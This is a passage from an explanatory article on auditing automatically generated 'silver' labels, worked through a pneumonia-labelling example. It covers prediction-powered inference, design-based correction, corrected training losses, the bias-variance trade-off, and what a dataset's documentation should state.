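The remedy is to check some of the confident labels too. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, make the same point about labels from human coders. If experts mainly review cases where two coders disagree, every case where the coders agree must still have some known chance of review. Otherwise nobody can measure the errors in cases that look easy.

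### Correcting an estimate

An audit sample can correct a statistic without anyone finding all the wrong labels. Suppose a labeler marks pneumonia "present" in 12% of 100,000 records, and experts check 1,000 of them at random:

| | Expert: present | Expert: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler: present | 80 | 40 |
| Labeler: absent | 10 | 870 |

The labeler got 50 of the 1,000 labels wrong, or 5%. The experts correct these errors by removing 40 cases and adding 10, a net reduction of 30 cases, or 3 percentage points. This lowers the estimate from 12% to 9%.

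The margin of error comes from how much the corrections vary. Each one is −1, 0 or +1. Their average is −0.03 and their variance is 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491, so the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.0491 / 1,000) = 0.014

The estimate is 9%, give or take 1.4 points. With only the 1,000 expert labels, the developer would also estimate 9%, but with a margin of 1.8 points. Reducing that margin to 1.4 points would take about 1,670 expert labels, so using the silver labels improves precision about as much as adding roughly 670 expert labels.

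This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that it gives valid margins of error without any assumptions about the labeler. A poor labeler only widens the margin. A later version, in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), multiplies the silver labels by a weight so that a poor labeler counts for less. In the example, a weight of about 0.66 would shrink the margin to 1.2 points.

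Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to stratified audits and to questions such as whether pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with a corrected value. In its simplest form, this is

corrected value = silver label + (expert label − silver label) / chance of being audited

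The second term is zero for records that nobody audited. In the example, each record had a 1% chance of being audited, so an audited false "present" gets 1 − 1/0.01 = −99, and an audited missed case gets 0 + 1/0.01 = 100. Neither number makes sense as a label for one patient, but the total over all the records is 12,000 − 4,000 + 1,000 = 9,000, which is again 9%.

Skipping the correction can be risky even when the labeler is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, using 90% accurate labels without correction produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

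The accuracy of the correction depends on the audit. An estimate for a hospital with 5% of the records would rest on about 50 of the 1,000 checks and have a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the experts read only the reports, the corrected figure describes what was written in them, which may differ from the patients' actual conditions.

Having several people check each record doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Chew and Williams simulated two human coders who tended to err on the same difficult cases. When the silver labels were corrected with the coders' majority label, the resulting intervals for a regression result never contained the true value. Chew and Williams therefore add a second correction, in which an expert reviews a known share of the coders' work. This restored accurate intervals, as long as the expert was right.

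### Correcting what a model learns

Knowing that the true figure is 9% does not show which labels are wrong. By the audit's estimate, about 4,000 of the 12,000 "present" labels are false, but the experts have identified only 40 of them. If only those 40 are corrected, a network trained on the labels will still learn from the remaining errors, roughly 3,960 of them.

The developer can use the audit's error rates to correct the model's cutoff if the labeler's errors don't depend on the case, but this correction doesn't fix a blind spot. The labeler wrongly marked 40 of 910 healthy patients "present" and missed 10 of 90 with pneumonia, so *a* is 0.044 and *b* is 0.111. The developer should therefore lower the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.47, according to the formula for class-conditional noise.

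Developers can also improve the labels themselves. GreenRFM added rules to the prompt, and Ye and colleagues used similar texts with trusted labels. After such changes, developers need a new audit sample because the old one has influenced the labels.

Another option is to put the correction into the training. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, build on a loss with three parts:

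loss = loss on expert labels + *λ* × (loss on unaudited silver labels − loss on the audited cases' silver labels)

Each part is an average over its cases. The last part, which is subtracted, estimates what the silver labels contribute to the loss, including their errors. The two parts in brackets are equal on average over many possible audits, so they cancel and leave the loss that correct labels would give. The weight *λ* runs from 0 to 1, and the method adjusts it during training so that poor silver labels count for less.

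Shoham and colleagues tested the corrected loss on groups that the labeler often got wrong. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, using about 700 correct labels and 16,500 from another model that had seen few people under 30. Combining the two sets without the correction gave worse results than training on the 700 alone. The corrected loss did better than both. The team did not test medical images.

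The method has a weakness when audits are small. With *λ* at 1, the expert and silver labels cancel out wherever they agree, so in the pneumonia example the whole correction would depend on the 50 audited records with errors. A blind spot that affects one record in a thousand might appear in only one of them. A large network could also memorize those 50 records instead of learning what they have in common.

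More silver labels don't remove this uncertainty. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that when a correction is right on average, its random error usually has a minimum that depends on the number of expert labels. They propose accepting some of the labeler's bias in return for less random error. The best share of the correction to apply is approximately

*a* = *B*² / (*B*² + *S*/*n*)

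where *B* is the size of the labeler's bias, *S* is the random variation that silver labels can't remove, and *n* is the number of expert labels. If *B*² is 0.01 and *S* is 1, the method applies half the correction with 100 expert labels and 99% of it with 10,000.

This trade is sensible when the goal is better average performance, as it was for Frankel and colleagues, who trained language models on human preferences. It is less suitable for rare blind spots. *B* is measured over all cases, so an error that affects 1% of them may barely change it, and the method could then leave most of that error uncorrected.

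Both methods also assume that the audited cases come from the same population as the unaudited ones. An audit at one hospital can't correct a labeler's misreading of an abbreviation used only at another. If the developer already knows about a systematic error like this, relabeling all the affected records, with a better prompt or by hand, is usually simpler than relying on a correction during training.

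### What a dataset's documentation should state

Someone who downloads a dataset of silver labels can't repeat most of these checks without the records, the prompt and an expert. The documentation therefore has to provide the following:

| Information | Why users need it |
|---|---|
| The labeler's version, the full prompt, and the parts of each record it read | A finding mentioned only in an unread section gets the wrong label |
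| A definition of each label | Users of a lymphadenopathy label need to know how large a node must be to count |
| The original outputs, including "uncertain" and blank | Users can choose their own conversion rules |
| The share of "present" labels for each finding and site | An unexpected difference can point to a misread phrase |
| How the developers chose the audited cases, and each case's chance of selection | Users can't weight the results without it |
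| Whether the experts saw the text, the image or both, and how often they agreed | An audit of the text can't detect omissions |
| Errors in each direction, by finding and by group | A single accuracy figure can hide a blind spot |
| Whether anyone used the audited cases to improve the prompt | If so, the measured accuracy is probably too high |
| The source of the test labels | A model can score well by copying the labeler |

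Gun asks for several of these, including the documents covered, the definition of the target, and an expert check of cases where all the models agree. Chew and Williams add that developers should store the selection probabilities with the labels, because users may not be able to reconstruct them later.

Developers should also publish the audited cases, with both the silver and the expert labels, wherever privacy rules allow. A summary might not include results for the hospital or age group a user cares about. With the cases, the user can calculate the correction for that group and check whether the audit contains enough of its records to be useful.
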